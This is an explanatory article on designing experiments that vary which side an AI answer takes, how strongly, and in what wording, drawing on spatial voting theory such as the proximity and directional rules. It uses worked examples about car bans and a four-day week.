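# Experiments that vary which side an AI answer takes, and how strongly, to learn how people rate it

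## What these experiments ask and why the shape of the ratings matters

In experiments on the stance of AI answers, a researcher writes several answers to one contested question, varying which side they take and how strongly. People then rate the answers. The aim is to learn whether they prefer the answer closest to their own view, the strongest answer on their own side, or one that takes no side.

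Suppose an AI gives five different answers to the question of whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. The first recommends lifting every existing limit on cars there. The second recommends keeping the centre open to cars apart from a few pedestrian streets. The third gives the case for and against and recommends nothing. The fourth recommends closing the centre to cars at weekends, and the fifth recommends banning them at all hours, permanently. If a resident would like somewhat fewer cars, that alone doesn't determine which answer she will rate highest. The weekend closure is closest to her own view, the full ban supports her side most strongly, and the answer that recommends nothing may seem fairest to her.

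She can give each answer a numerical rating, or make a pairwise choice by picking the better of two answers. Developers of AI systems train a reward model on large numbers of these ratings or choices to predict how a person would score a new answer. They then train the AI system toward answers that the reward model scores highly, so whether raters prefer the weekend closure or the full ban affects the finished system.

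The word "strong" is too imprecise to describe the difference between those two answers. *Stance direction* is the side an answer takes. *Position extremity* is how far the position it recommends lies from the *neutral point*, where an answer favours neither side. Extremity is separate from forceful wording, since an answer can propose a total ban in mild words. On a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), with the neutral point at 0, the five answers are at −3, −1, 0, +1 and +3. An answer's position is *c* and a rater's position is *v*; the resident has *v* = +1. Her *rating curve* is the score she gives an answer as a function of *c*. The table gives three invented curves for her, on a rating scale from 1 to 7.

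| What the rater rewards | c = −3 | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = +1 | c = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to her own view | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Strength on her own side | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Taking no side | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The curves for closeness and for neutrality are *single-peaked*, meaning the rating is highest at a point inside the range of answers and falls on either side. The curve for strength is *monotone*, meaning it keeps rising toward one end. If a study offered only the mild answers −1 and +1, the resident would choose +1 whether she rewards closeness or strength, and researchers would conclude that she likes to be agreed with. They would be right in both cases, but this would tell them little about what a system trained on her choices would learn. Offering her a choice between +1 and +3 would show which of the two she rewards.

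### Peaks at the end of the scale

The term "single-peaked" comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948 for committees that vote on a quantity such as a tax rate. He expected each member to have a favourite value and to like other values less the further they were from it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the modern definition. When the alternatives are ordered along an axis, a voter's ranking is single-peaked if she prefers alternative *b* to alternative *a* whenever *b* lies between her first choice and *a*. Equivalently, her ranking has no valley, meaning that she never prefers two alternatives to one that lies between them on the axis.

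This definition allows *t* to lie at either end of the axis. In one example from Elkind and colleagues, the axis runs a, b, c, d and a voter ranks the alternatives in that order, from a down to d. Her favourite is at one end of the axis, and her ranking still meets the definition. The definition Grofman uses in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* is equally broad. It allows the slope of the curve to change sign "at most once, from up to down", so a curve that never turns also qualifies. Ballester and Haeringer state explicitly that preferences that always rise or always fall along the axis count as single-peaked.

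This breadth does no harm in voting theory. The best-known theorem about such preferences is that the median voter's favourite cannot lose a majority vote against any other alternative. The proof assumes only that each voter's liking falls with distance from her favourite in either direction, wherever that favourite lies. In the study of ratings, however, the formal definition would erase the contrast at issue, because the closeness curve and the strength curve in the table both meet it. Showing that raters have single-peaked preferences in the formal sense does not rule out that they want the most extreme answer available. Rating experiments therefore need the narrower definition, which requires the peak to lie inside the range.

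A rater at the end of the scale can also seem to reward strength when she rewards only closeness. If a second resident stands at *v* = +3 and takes off one point for each step of distance, as the first resident does in the top row, she will give the five answers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The mild resident who rewards strength gives the same scores. A monotone curve is evidence for a taste for strength only if the rater's own position lies well inside the scale, so an experiment has to measure *v* as well as the ratings.

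An experiment also has to average the ratings separately for raters with different positions. Suppose half of a sample stands at +3 and half at −3, and all of them use the same rule to rate answers higher the closer they are to their own position. If one half scores the answers 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, the other half scores them 7, 5, 4, 3, 1. Every answer then averages 4, so the average curve is flat even though nobody in the sample is indifferent.

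### Vignettes, factors and random assignment

These curves are hard to draw from records of ordinary ratings, because a strong answer in those records usually differs from a mild one in more than its strength. It may come from a different author or AI system, be shorter, contain more errors, or concern a topic on which the evidence mostly favors one side. The person rating it may also have asked for a strong answer. If strong answers score lower, any of these differences could be the cause.

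Survey researchers address the same problem with the *vignette study*, in which respondents read and judge short descriptions of people or situations whose details the researcher varies systematically. In *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011) trace the method to the 1951 dissertation of the sociologist Peter Rossi, who used it to measure social status and household prestige. Rossi called for a technique that would show how much each of several causes affects people's judgements, and so reveal the principles by which they judge. His version, the *factorial survey*, describes each case by a set of attributes, or factors, each with a few possible values, or levels. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig write in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* that the method can isolate single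 factors that are "often confounded in reality".

Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, wanted to know whether Austrians think that women and men should earn the same for the same job. A direct question would have drawn the socially approved reply, so the researchers described imaginary employees and asked respondents to name a fair income for each. One was a 29-year-old architect with a college degree, five years of experience and three months of parental leave. The descriptions varied gender at two levels and education, experience, industry and parental leave at three levels each. Combining these levels in every possible way gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 descriptions. An experiment that crosses all its factors like this is called *factorial*. No respondent could sensibly judge all 162, so each received a small set.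 *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* distinguishes sets drawn at random, as is traditional in factorial surveys, from sets composed by an experimental plan.

In an experiment on AI answers, raters judge an answer instead of a described employee. This is better in one respect, because the text of an answer is what people judge in practice, while a paragraph about an architect only stands in for a person. However, raters in an experiment did not ask the question themselves.

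Stance direction and position extremity are the natural factors to cross. An answer at the neutral point has no direction, so the five answers about cars are two directions times two levels of extremity, plus one neutral answer outside the grid. Crossing matters because the effect of strength may depend on the side. If the resident rewards strength on her own side, going from the mild to the strong answer raises her rating by two points among the answers in favour (from 5 to 7) and lowers it by two among the answers against (from 3 to 1). Averaging over both sides would make extremity seem to have no effect on her, when it has a large one that reverses with direction. Statisticians call such a dependence an *interaction*. If she instead rewards closeness, the same step lowers her rating by two points on either side, and there is no interaction.

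Crossing the factors makes the answers comparable, and *random assignment* makes the people who rate them comparable. Because raters don't choose which answer they see, those who rate the strong answer resemble those who rate the mild one in age, politics and patience, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. For example, Sauer and colleagues randomly assigned 1,634 respondents in a German survey to nine versions of a questionnaire, which differed in how many vignettes each person had to rate and how much detail each vignette contained. They then checked that the nine groups did not differ in age or education.

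Random assignment does not, however, remove a difference that the researcher has accidentally written into the texts. Steiner and colleagues report making this mistake in their own study, where they gave imaginary employees nine common surnames and always paired each surname with the same occupation. They noticed only after the fieldwork that they could not separate the effect of an occupation from the effect of a name, and that some of the names, such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith), call trades to mind. They judge the damage negligible because those trades had nothing to do with the occupations in the study. The same mistake could matter more in an experiment on AI answers. If every answer at +3 also contains an extra statistic, randomisation cannot show whether raters liked the full ban or the statistic.

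Control of this kind gives an experiment *internal validity*, meaning that it supports conclusions about cause and effect within the experiment. Whether those conclusions hold beyond the experiment is a separate question, called *external validity*. Steiner and colleagues point out that a random sample of a population lets researchers generalize the result to that population, but not to other factors, levels or settings. Even a well-measured curve for car bans is therefore weak evidence about how people rate answers on abortion or immigration.

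### Why two levels of strength cannot show a peak

The simplest factorial experiments give each factor two levels, which is enough for many purposes but not for finding the shape of a curve. Suppose that a study offers raters only the weekend closure (+1) and the full ban (+3), and that they give them 5 and 6 on average. These scores fit a straight line that passes through 5.5 at +2 and keeps rising. They also fit a curve that climbs to 7 at +2, perhaps for a daily ban with exemptions for residents, and drops back to 6 at +3. If the scores were reversed, with 6 for the closure and 5 for the ban, the fall could be the far side of a peak or part of a curve that declines all the way from −3. The study can establish a difference between the two answers, but it cannot distinguish a monotone curve from a single-peaked one, however many raters it has.

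The formal definition also implies that three levels are the fewest at which the rival shapes produce different data. The no-valley test compares a middle alternative with two outer ones, so it can't be applied to only two alternatives. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways without ties. Two of these rankings put the middle alternative first, which is a peak inside the range, two put it last, which is a valley, and two follow the order of the axis in one direction or the other, which makes them monotone.

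More levels make the test stricter. Elkind and colleagues observe that in a single-peaked ranking, only an alternative at one end of the axis can come last. Once that one is removed, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two remaining ends. With five answers, there are four such choices between two ends, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 120 possible rankings pass the test. Two of the 16 are monotone, and the other 14 peak at one of the three middle answers. A rater who scored answers carelessly would seldom produce one of the 16 by chance.

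The five answers about cars have only two levels of extremity on each side, but the neutral answer adds a third point, so scores at 0, +1 and +3 can show a peak at +1. This works as long as raters treat the neutral answer as the zero point of the same scale. They may instead rate it lower because it recommends nothing. The high score at +1 would then reflect a preference for some recommendation as much as a preference for a moderate one. Using answers at +1, +2 and +3 avoids this problem, but it can't reveal a peak at +1 or below, because the scores would only decline.

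Three levels can also miss a peak if they are in the wrong places. With answers at −3, 0 and +3, a rater who stands at *v* = +2 and rewards closeness gives scores of 2, 5 and 6. These scores rise throughout, although her true curve peaks at +2. Black, as quoted by Vlek (2009) in *Duncan Black*, described the valuations of committee members as "isolated points on single-peaked curves", and a set of written answers also yields only isolated points. The ratings will not show a peak that falls between two answers or beyond the last one. To detect a peak, the researcher needs an answer close to the rater's own position and at least one further out on each side.

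## The rival rating curves and the comparisons that tell them apart

The resident who wants somewhat fewer cars resembles a voter who wants somewhat higher spending on health care. That voter may prefer the candidate whose position is closest to hers, or the one who campaigns hardest for higher spending. Political scientists have argued since 1989 about which candidate such voters prefer. Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, counted more than 50 journal articles on the question, with data from more than 20 countries, and concluded that the usual data could not answer it. The debate is still useful for studying ratings of AI answers because it produced exact formulas for the rival curves and, eventually, a way to find the few comparisons for which the formulas give different predictions.

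### Three formulas

Under the *proximity rule*, a person likes a candidate less the further the candidate stands from her. With *v* for her position and *c* for the candidate's, researchers usually write

U = −(v − c)²

where U, for utility, measures how much she likes the candidate. U is 0 when the two positions coincide and negative everywhere else. Because of the square, a candidate two steps away loses 4 points and one three steps away loses 9. Some researchers use the plain distance instead, as the resident did when she took off one point per step. For any one person the order of the candidates is the same either way, since the nearer of two candidates is still the nearer after squaring. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, add that the two versions rarely differ much in real data.

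The challenge to this rule came from Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*. They assumed that most people have only a diffuse preference for a certain direction of policy, which they hold with more or less intensity. On this reading, +1 stands for a mild wish to go in the plus direction, and no particular policy corresponds to it. Their *directional rule* is

U = v × c

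The product is positive when voter and candidate are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. For a voter at +1, each step the candidate takes toward the plus end adds one point, and for a voter at +3 it adds three. The curve is a straight line, so everyone on the plus side ranks the candidates in the same order, however strong their views. As Tomz and Van Houweling explain, the idea is that voters regard intense candidates as more reliable and more committed to the cause.

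Taken literally, the formula implies that every voter on a side prefers that side's most extreme candidate. Rabinowitz and Macdonald therefore added a *region of acceptability*, a limit beyond which candidates lose support. Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*, find this limit ad hoc. They argue that its location is arbitrary and that the sharp drop in support at the edge is implausible. A socialist and a right-wing voter also disagree about which candidates are extreme.

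The limit also makes peaks harder to interpret. If raters follow the directional rule but mark down every answer beyond +2, their curves will peak at +2 and look like a preference for moderate answers. Comparing raters with different views can help tell the two apart. Raters at +1 and +2 who share a limit will have the same peak, whereas under the proximity rule each rater's curve peaks at her own position.

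A liking for neutrality has the simplest formula:

U = −c²

The neutrality rule does not include the rater's own position, so people on opposite sides of the question give the same scores. Neutrality is not one of the competing theories in the voting debate, though Merrill and Grofman use the same term to modify the directional rule, lowering support for candidates as they move away from the neutral point. For AI answers, neutrality has to be a separate rule.

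The table applies the formulas to the resident, at *v* = +1, on a ladder with seven rungs.

| Rule | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, −(v − c)² | −16 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Directional, v × c | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neutrality, −c² | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |

Only the order and shape of the scores within a row are meaningful, because each formula has its own unit. A rater exactly at the neutral point would produce different rows. Her proximity and neutrality scores would be the same, so her ratings could not distinguish between those two rules. The directional rule would give every answer a score of 0, so a flat curve from her would be evidence for that rule if she was paying attention.

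### An equation with a movable peak

People need not follow any of these rules in its pure form. Lewis and King wrote down a more general equation that contains the proximity and directional rules as special cases:

U = a − bv·v² − bc·c² + b2·(2vc)

Here *a*, *bv*, *bc* and *b2* are constants to estimate from data. If *bv*, *bc* and *b2* are equal and positive, the last three terms combine into a multiple of −(v − c)², which is the proximity rule. If *bv* and *bc* are zero and *b2* is positive, only the product of *v* and *c* remains, which is the directional rule. If *bc* is positive and the other two are zero, the equation describes a liking for neutrality. Lewis and King offered the equation as a way to test the theories, not as a description of how anybody thinks.

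To find the best answer for a given rater, hold *v* fixed and let *c* vary. The terms *a* and *bv·v²* do not change, and the slope of the rest is

−2·bc·c + 2·b2·v

At the top of the curve the slope is zero. Setting it to zero and solving for *c* gives the position of the peak, *c\**:

c\* = (b2 / bc) · v

This holds as long as *bc* is above zero. If *bc* equals zero, the curve is a straight line with no peak, and if *bc* is negative, it has a valley where the peak would be. The constant *bv* does not appear in the result because it raises or lowers all of a rater's scores without moving her favourite.

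The ratio *b2/bc* therefore places the rules on a single line. At 0 the rater wants a neutral answer, at one half she wants an answer on her own side but milder than her position, and at 1 she wants an answer at her position. At 2 she wants an answer twice as far from neutral as her position, but no further. As the ratio grows without limit, her curve straightens into the directional one.

Suppose that *bc* = 0.2 and *b2* = 0.4, so the ratio is 2. If we leave out the terms that do not depend on *c*, the resident at +1 scores the answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 as 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. Her curve peaks at +2, as the formula requires. A neighbour at +2 with the same constants scores the same answers as 0, 1.4, 2.4 and 3.0. Her curve peaks at +4, where she would give 3.2, but the ladder ends at +3, so she appears to want the strongest answer available.

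The two women have the same taste in answers but different opinions, though a researcher who looked at their curves separately would probably conclude that one likes moderate answers and the other likes extreme ones. With a ratio of 2, everyone at +1.5 or beyond will look monotone on this ladder, so adding more respondents with strong views will not help tell the rival curves apart. That requires raters close enough to the neutral point for their peak to fall on the ladder, so that researchers can see whether the peak moves outward as *v* does.

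### Critical comparisons

The same equation shows what a choice between two answers can reveal. Call the two answers *c1* and *c2*, with *c2* the higher on the scale. Subtracting one score from the other gives

U(c2) − U(c1) = (c2 − c1) · [2·b2·v − bc·(c1 + c2)]

Since *c2* − *c1* is positive, the sign of the expression depends on the bracket. With *bc* above zero, the bracket is positive exactly when the midpoint of the two answers, (c1 + c2)/2, lies below *c\**. The researcher can therefore learn from a single choice only which side of the midpoint the rater's peak is on. Merrill and Grofman reach an equivalent result by shrinking each candidate's position toward the neutral point. They call the shrunken position the candidate's "shadow" and show that voters choose the candidate whose shadow is nearer. With a ratio of 2, each shadow is half as far from the neutral point as the original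 position, so the resident treats the full ban at +3 as if it were at +1.5.

A *critical comparison* is a pair that two rules rank in opposite order. Tomz and Van Houweling prove that the proximity and directional rules disagree when the candidates' midpoint lies on the voter's own side and further from neutral than she does, and in no other case. For the resident at +1, they disagree exactly when the midpoint is above +1. The next table shows her choice in six pairs. Its last column uses the mixed constants from the example, with a peak at +2.

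| Pair | Midpoint | Proximity | Directional | Neutrality | Mixed, peak at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or +1 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 or +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 or +3 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | no preference |
| 0 or +3 | +1.5 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| +2 or +3 | +2.5 | +2 | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| −1 or +3 | +1 | no preference | +3 | −1 | +3 |

Choosing the weekend closure (+1) over the full ban (+3) is evidence against the directional rule, but it does not establish the proximity rule, because a resident who prefers neutrality would also choose the closure, as the less partisan answer. The choice between 0 and +3 tests the directional rule more severely, because a resident who picks 0 gives up all support for her own side to avoid an answer she finds too strong. But a resident who prefers neutrality would also pick 0, and only the comparison of 0 with +1 distinguishes her from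 one who follows the proximity rule.

The mixed column shows how a study with only one critical comparison can go wrong. The mixed resident chooses +2 over +1, which makes her look like a directional rater, but she also chooses +2 over +3, which makes her look like a proximity rater. It takes both choices to place her peak between +1.5 and +2.5.

Fewer pairs allow such a test when raters hold stronger views. For a rater at +2, the pair's midpoint has to exceed +2. Only the pair +2 and +3 on this ladder meets that condition, and no pair works for a rater at +3.

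### Why election surveys could not settle the matter

National election surveys have the same difficulty. Many of them ask respondents to place themselves and the parties on a seven-point scale. Tomz and Van Houweling went through the 196 possible arrangements of one voter and two candidates on such a scale and found only eight in which a more intense candidate faces a less intense one who is closer to the voter. Six of the eight include a candidate at the end of the scale, and a defender of directional theory can always reply that this candidate lies outside the region of acceptability. That leaves two strong tests, about 1% of the total. On the scale from −3 to +3, they are a voter at +1 choosing between candidates at +1 and +2, and a voter at −1 choosing between candidates at −1 and −2.

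By this standard, the pairs that include +3 are contested tests. They are still useful for AI answers, but a study that relies on them alone will not persuade someone who believes raters punish positions for being extreme. The eight arrangements also seem to leave out pairs of a neutral candidate and one at the end of the scale, although the theorem about midpoints allows them. This matters little for candidates, but for AI answers it leaves out the comparison of 0 with +3.

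Lewis and King reached a more discouraging conclusion with a different method. They fitted their general equation to the Norwegian Election Study of 1989, in which respondents gave each of seven parties a "feeling thermometer" score from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and placed themselves and the parties on six issues. Without corrections, *bv* was close to zero, *b2* was clearly positive, and *bc* was usually positive. These estimates support neither pure theory, since the directional rule requires *bc* to be zero and the proximity rule requires *bv* to be as large as the others.

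On the general left–right scale, *b2* was 0.64 and *bc* was 0.32, which gives a ratio of 2 in the peak formula, as in the example of the two neighbours. The ratio was about 0.8 on agriculture and 0.6 on immigration, so voters would favour parties somewhat milder than themselves on these issues. On health policy *bc* was negative, which implies a valley instead of a peak. These numbers deserve little weight, for the reason Lewis and King go on to explain.

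Respondents supplied the parties' positions, and people tend to place a party they like close to their own view, whatever made them like it. This tendency, called projection, makes closeness look like the cause of the liking. To deal with it, Macdonald, Rabinowitz and Ola Listhaug gave each party a single position, the average of all respondents' placements. They also gave each party its own constant in the equation, to absorb scandals and other things that make a party unpopular with everyone. But once a party has a single position, its *c²* is the same for every respondent, and so is its constant, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the party's extremity from the effect of its scandals. They could therefore no longer estimate the coefficient *bc*, and the test depended on *bv*, which was near zero. The directional model then explained 36% of the variation in scores and the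 proximity model 29%.

Anders Westholm, who defended proximity theory, worried instead that one person's 70 on the thermometer may be another's 60. He gave each *voter* her own constant, which absorbs *v²* just as the party constants absorb *c²*. This removed *bv* from the test and left *bc*, which was generally well above zero. The proximity model now did better, by 47% to 43%. Both sides used the same Norwegian data, which could not support both corrections at once. Each side had a good reason for its correction, but each correction removed the coefficient that would have counted against that side's theory.

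However, only one of the two corrections interferes with finding where ratings peak. The peak depends only on *bc* and *b2*, so rating studies can freely use a separate constant for each rater. But when each answer has a fixed position, a separate constant for each answer removes the coefficient that bends the curve. The same problem arises if an experimenter writes only one text per rung.

Lewis and King recommended an experiment in which the researcher sets both *v* and *c* without error. A researcher can hardly assign people their political views, but she can assign the candidates' positions, which removes projection and the correlation between a party's position and its scandals.

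### Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment

Tomz and Van Houweling also wanted to deal with a third explanation for liking strong candidates, *discounting*. The political scientist Bernard Grofman had proposed in 1985 that voters do not expect politicians to deliver all they promise. A voter who wants health spending to rise by 5% may back a candidate who promises more, because she expects the result to fall somewhere between current policy and the promise. If *Q* is current policy and α is the weight she gives it, a candidate at *c* will produce the policy

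p = α·Q + (1 − α)·c

and she chooses the candidate whose *p* is closest to her own position. Take a voter at +1, with current policy at −1 and α = 0.5. She expects a candidate at +1 to bring policy to 0, and a candidate at +3 to bring it to +1, exactly where she wants it. She votes for the candidate at +3 although she has no liking for strength.

Adams, Bishin and Dow (2004), in *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, studied 95 US Senate races and named both explanations for why voters might prefer candidates more extreme than themselves, but could not tell the two apart. Changing the position of current policy, *Q*, separates them. If *Q* is at +2 instead of −1, the same voter expects a policy of +1.5 from the candidate at +1 and +2.5 from the candidate at +3, and switches to the candidate at +1. A directional voter prefers the candidate at +3 in both cases.

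The experiment was part of an internet survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults, conducted from December 2005 to June 2006. Respondents first placed themselves on an 11-point scale of federal health care policy, from −5 to +5, with verbal labels only at the two ends. They then saw the positions of two candidates, A and B, on the same scale and said which candidate they preferred on this issue. They were asked where current government policy stood only after making this choice, because asking earlier might have prompted them to take that policy into account.

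The positions of A and B depended on the respondent's own stated position. Tomz and Van Houweling dropped people at −5 and +5, for whom all the rules favour the same candidate, and people at 0, for whom the directional rule favours neither. For the rest, they drew the candidates' positions so that each rule would make a clear prediction. They calculated that if they had placed the candidates purely at random, at least one rule would have made no prediction in 23% of cases, and all the rules would have favoured the same candidate in 65%. Another 9% would have been uninformative for other reasons, leaving only 3% informative. Tailoring the positions made informative cases 13 times as common. Without it, they would have needed more than 20,000 interviews to get as many informative cases as they did from 1,564.

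Those 1,564 people made one choice each, and 1,045 of the choices were informative. These 1,045 choices fall into three situations. In all three, the proximity rule predicts that people will choose the nearer candidate, and the table shows how many chose the other.

| Rules that favour the more distant candidate | Respondents | Share who chose that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 15.5% |
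| Directional only | 261 | 25.7% |
| Directional and discounting | 320 | 44.7% |

The first row measures carelessness, since nobody following any of the rules should have chosen the more distant candidate. If everyone errs at this rate of 15.5%, the 25.7% in the next row includes some proximity voters and discounters who made a mistake and leaves out some directional voters who also made one. The corrected share of directional voters is (0.257 − 0.155) / (1 − 2 × 0.155), or 14.7%. A similar calculation from the last two rows gives 27.6% for discounting. The remaining 57.7% follow the proximity rule.

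The order of these shares did not change when Tomz and Van Houweling tried other assumptions about errors, but the directional share did. It fell to between 0.4% and 4.3%, depending on the details, when they allowed people to err more often in close calls. Directional voters made up a quarter of strong partisans but only 3% of independents, so an average over a whole sample can be a poor guide to a group of raters with an unusual share of committed people. Removing the candidates at −5 and +5 made almost no difference, so on this issue there was little sign that voters penalise the ends of the scale.

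One choice per person cannot show whether 15% of people are entirely directional or many people are slightly directional. Tomz and Van Houweling acknowledge this, but lean toward the view that different people use different rules, because the shares varied so much between groups. However, a population of mixed raters with different ratios of *b2* to *bc* could produce similar numbers. With ratings, a person who scores five or seven answers to one question traces out part of her own curve, so the researcher can look for her peak directly instead of inferring a type from one decision.

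### The issue, the scale and the boundary between sides

Other experiments with invented candidates also mostly found that closeness matters more. Claassen (2007), in *Ideology and Evaluation in an Experimental Setting*, measured reactions to candidates in cases where the two theories make very different predictions, and concluded that proximity matters and direction does not. Paolino and Lacy, in the replication data for *Testing proximity versus directional voting using experiments*, describe a study that showed randomly assigned subjects fictitious candidates with controlled positions and related the subjects' ratings to their ideology. They report "reasonably strong support" for proximity theory and little for directional theory.

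A later experiment in *Direction Versus Proximity* (Claassen, 2009) again found proximity behaviour for general ideology and military spending, but directional behaviour for opinions about abortion, especially among people who oppose it. Claassen suggests that some issues may lend themselves to comparisons of distance and others to comparisons of direction. People can easily think of a budget as too high, whereas many see abortion as a matter of being for or against. Someone who studies only AI answers about car bans and tax rates might therefore find clear peaks in the ratings and wrongly expect the same pattern for the answers that cause the most controversy.

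The wording of the scale can have a similar effect within a single issue. Banda and Kropko (2018), in *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models*, asked participants in a nationally representative survey to place themselves on a scale and choose between two candidates. The proximity model predicted a vote for one candidate, and the directional model predicted a vote for the other. They varied how the survey described the positions on the scale. People were more likely to vote by proximity when they understood the scale as a range of policies, and more likely to vote directionally when they understood it as degrees of intensity for the liberal or the conservative side.

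This finding complicates rating experiments, because the most common way to measure a rater's position is a scale of intensity, from "strongly against" to "strongly for". A resident who answers such a question about cars may start thinking in sides before she reads the first answer. A scale that attaches a policy to each point, from lifting all limits to a permanent ban, may lead her to think in distances instead. There may be no neutral wording. A careful study could give each version to half of the raters and check whether the peak moves. Showing candidates as points on a line may itself encourage thinking in distances, though *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions* (Artiga González and Granic, 2019) described candidates by text alone and still found mostly proximity votes.

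None of the formulas so far allows for a sudden drop at the neutral point. Bølstad and Dinas proposed in 2017 that supporting anything on the other side carries an extra penalty, because people treat their side as a group they belong to. Pickup, Kimbrough and De Rooij, in the replication data for *Crossing the Line*, describe an experiment that measured the norm against crossing over. A rater of this kind might score by closeness within her own side, then mark down −1 far more than its one-step distance from 0 would justify. Lewis and King's equation gives a smooth curve, so it would miss this drop. An experimenter can look for the drop by comparing −1 and +3. Both are two steps from the resident at +1, so she has no preference between them if she cares only about distance. If raters like her consistently choose +3, they care about sides, though this comparison cannot show whether they also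 care about strength.

### From choosing a candidate to rating an answer

The algebra applies to answers as it does to candidates, and so does the practical advice to find out where the rater stands, work out which pairs are critical for her, and show her those. An answer to one question has fewer other attributes than a candidate, who usually comes with positions on many issues, a party and a face. Tomz and Van Houweling had to reduce their candidates to the letters A and B to remove these. But an answer still has its own length, tone and arguments.

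The percentages may not carry over to AI answers, because part of what moves voters has no equivalent in rating. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, explains that parties in parliamentary systems have to bargain with one another, so voters often compensate by supporting a party more extreme than themselves. An AI answer doesn't have to bargain in a coalition, so raters may have no reason to discount. If so, the 27.6% who discounted in the health care experiment should behave like proximity raters, and the split between proximity and directional raters would be roughly 85% to 15%. That is a guess from one issue in one country, but it is specific enough for a study of AI answers to test.

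Discounting might also return in a different form, because some raters know that developers will use their scores to train a system. A resident who believes that the system or the other raters currently favour motorists has a reason to score the full ban higher than she thinks it deserves, in the hope of moving the average towards her own view. Her ratings would then look directional for the same reason that a discounter's vote does. Researchers could test whether people do this by telling a random half of the raters that their scores will train a system and the other half that they will not. Both statements would have to be true, so the researchers would need to keep the second half's scores out of training.

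There is also less reason to expect the directional rule to apply to AI answers. Voters may like intense candidates because intensity is a sign that a politician will stay committed under pressure after the election. An answer about cars involves no later conduct for the resident to predict. She may still enjoy strong support for her side, or find it more useful in an argument with her neighbour, but the experiments on candidates do not measure how much she values that.

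The voting experiments are least helpful on neutral answers. A neutral candidate still seeks power, and his voters get a policy if he wins, whereas an answer that recommends nothing leaves the decision to the reader, who may want exactly that from an AI. The voting experiments contrasted proximity with direction, so they didn't need a rule under which people on both sides prefer 0. A study of AI answers does need one, and so has to add the pair 0 and +1 to the critical comparisons from those experiments.

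## Separating how far an answer goes, how forcefully it speaks and how certain it sounds

The critical comparisons assume that the answers at +1 and +3 differ only in position, but written answers seldom do. If a researcher tells a writer or an AI to make an answer "stronger", the new version will probably go further in what it recommends, use more forceful words and sound more certain. A rater who prefers the new version may like only one of these changes and dislike the others.

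The scale from −3 to +3 measures *position extremity*. *Rhetorical intensity* is how forcefully a given position is worded, and *epistemic certainty* is how sure the answer sounds, from hedged to categorical. "Perhaps we should abolish prisons" is extreme but uncertain, while "parking fines should undoubtedly go up by a pound" is mild but certain. Warmth and flattery may also change, but they concern the tone taken toward the reader.

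### Eight answers about a four-day week

Suppose the question is whether the government should promote a four-day working week. An answer that supports a voluntary trial scores +1, and one that supports a legal mandate scores +3. Crossing these two positions with plain or vivid wording, and with hedged or categorical claims, gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 answers.

| Wording and certainty | Voluntary trial (+1) | Legal mandate (+3) |
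|---|---|---|
| Plain, hedged | The five-day week may be tiring people out. The government should probably invite firms to try four days. | The five-day week may be tiring people out. The government should probably require firms by law to adopt four days. |
| Plain, categorical | The five-day week is tiring people out. The government should certainly invite firms to try four days. | The five-day week is tiring people out. The government should certainly require firms by law to adopt four days. |
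| Vivid, hedged | The five-day week may be grinding people into the dust. The government should probably invite firms to try four days. | The five-day week may be grinding people into the dust. The government should probably require firms by law to adopt four days. |
| Vivid, categorical | The five-day week is grinding people into the dust. The government should certainly invite firms to try four days. | The five-day week is grinding people into the dust. The government should certainly require firms by law to adopt four days. |

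Every answer gives one reason and is 17 to 22 words long. The end of the second sentence determines the position, and the image in the first determines the vividness. The certainty depends on the choice between "may be" and "is" and between "probably" and "certainly". The separation is imperfect because the vivid answers also claim more harm, since work that grinds people into the dust leaves them worse off than work that tires them out.

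Some of the combinations sound odd. "May be grinding people into the dust" pairs an alarming image with a tentative verb. The hedged mandate proposes a legal duty for every employer but justifies it with a "probably". The vivid, categorical version of the trial answer describes a disaster but proposes only a voluntary trial. Governments also run trials to find out whether something works, so readers may find the answer at +1 less certain even when it contains the word "certainly".

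Awkward wording can produce effects that look like findings. Suppose a rater at +1 prefers answers close to her own position, giving the trial 7 and the mandate 5, but takes a point off any answer that reads awkwardly. If the plain, hedged mandate seems awkward to her, she gives it 4, which is 3 points below the plain, hedged trial. If the vivid, categorical trial also seems awkward, she gives it 6, which is only 1 point above the vivid, categorical mandate. An analyst would conclude that extremity matters three times as much to her when answers are plain and hedged, even though the difference comes from the awkward wording.

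Leaving out odd combinations, such as hedged mandates, would make position and certainty rise together again, because every remaining mandate would be categorical. It is better to tone down the vivid wording, write several versions of each combination, and ask people outside the experiment how natural each version sounds. Some oddness will remain after any rewriting because it comes from the combination itself.

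### Research on intense language

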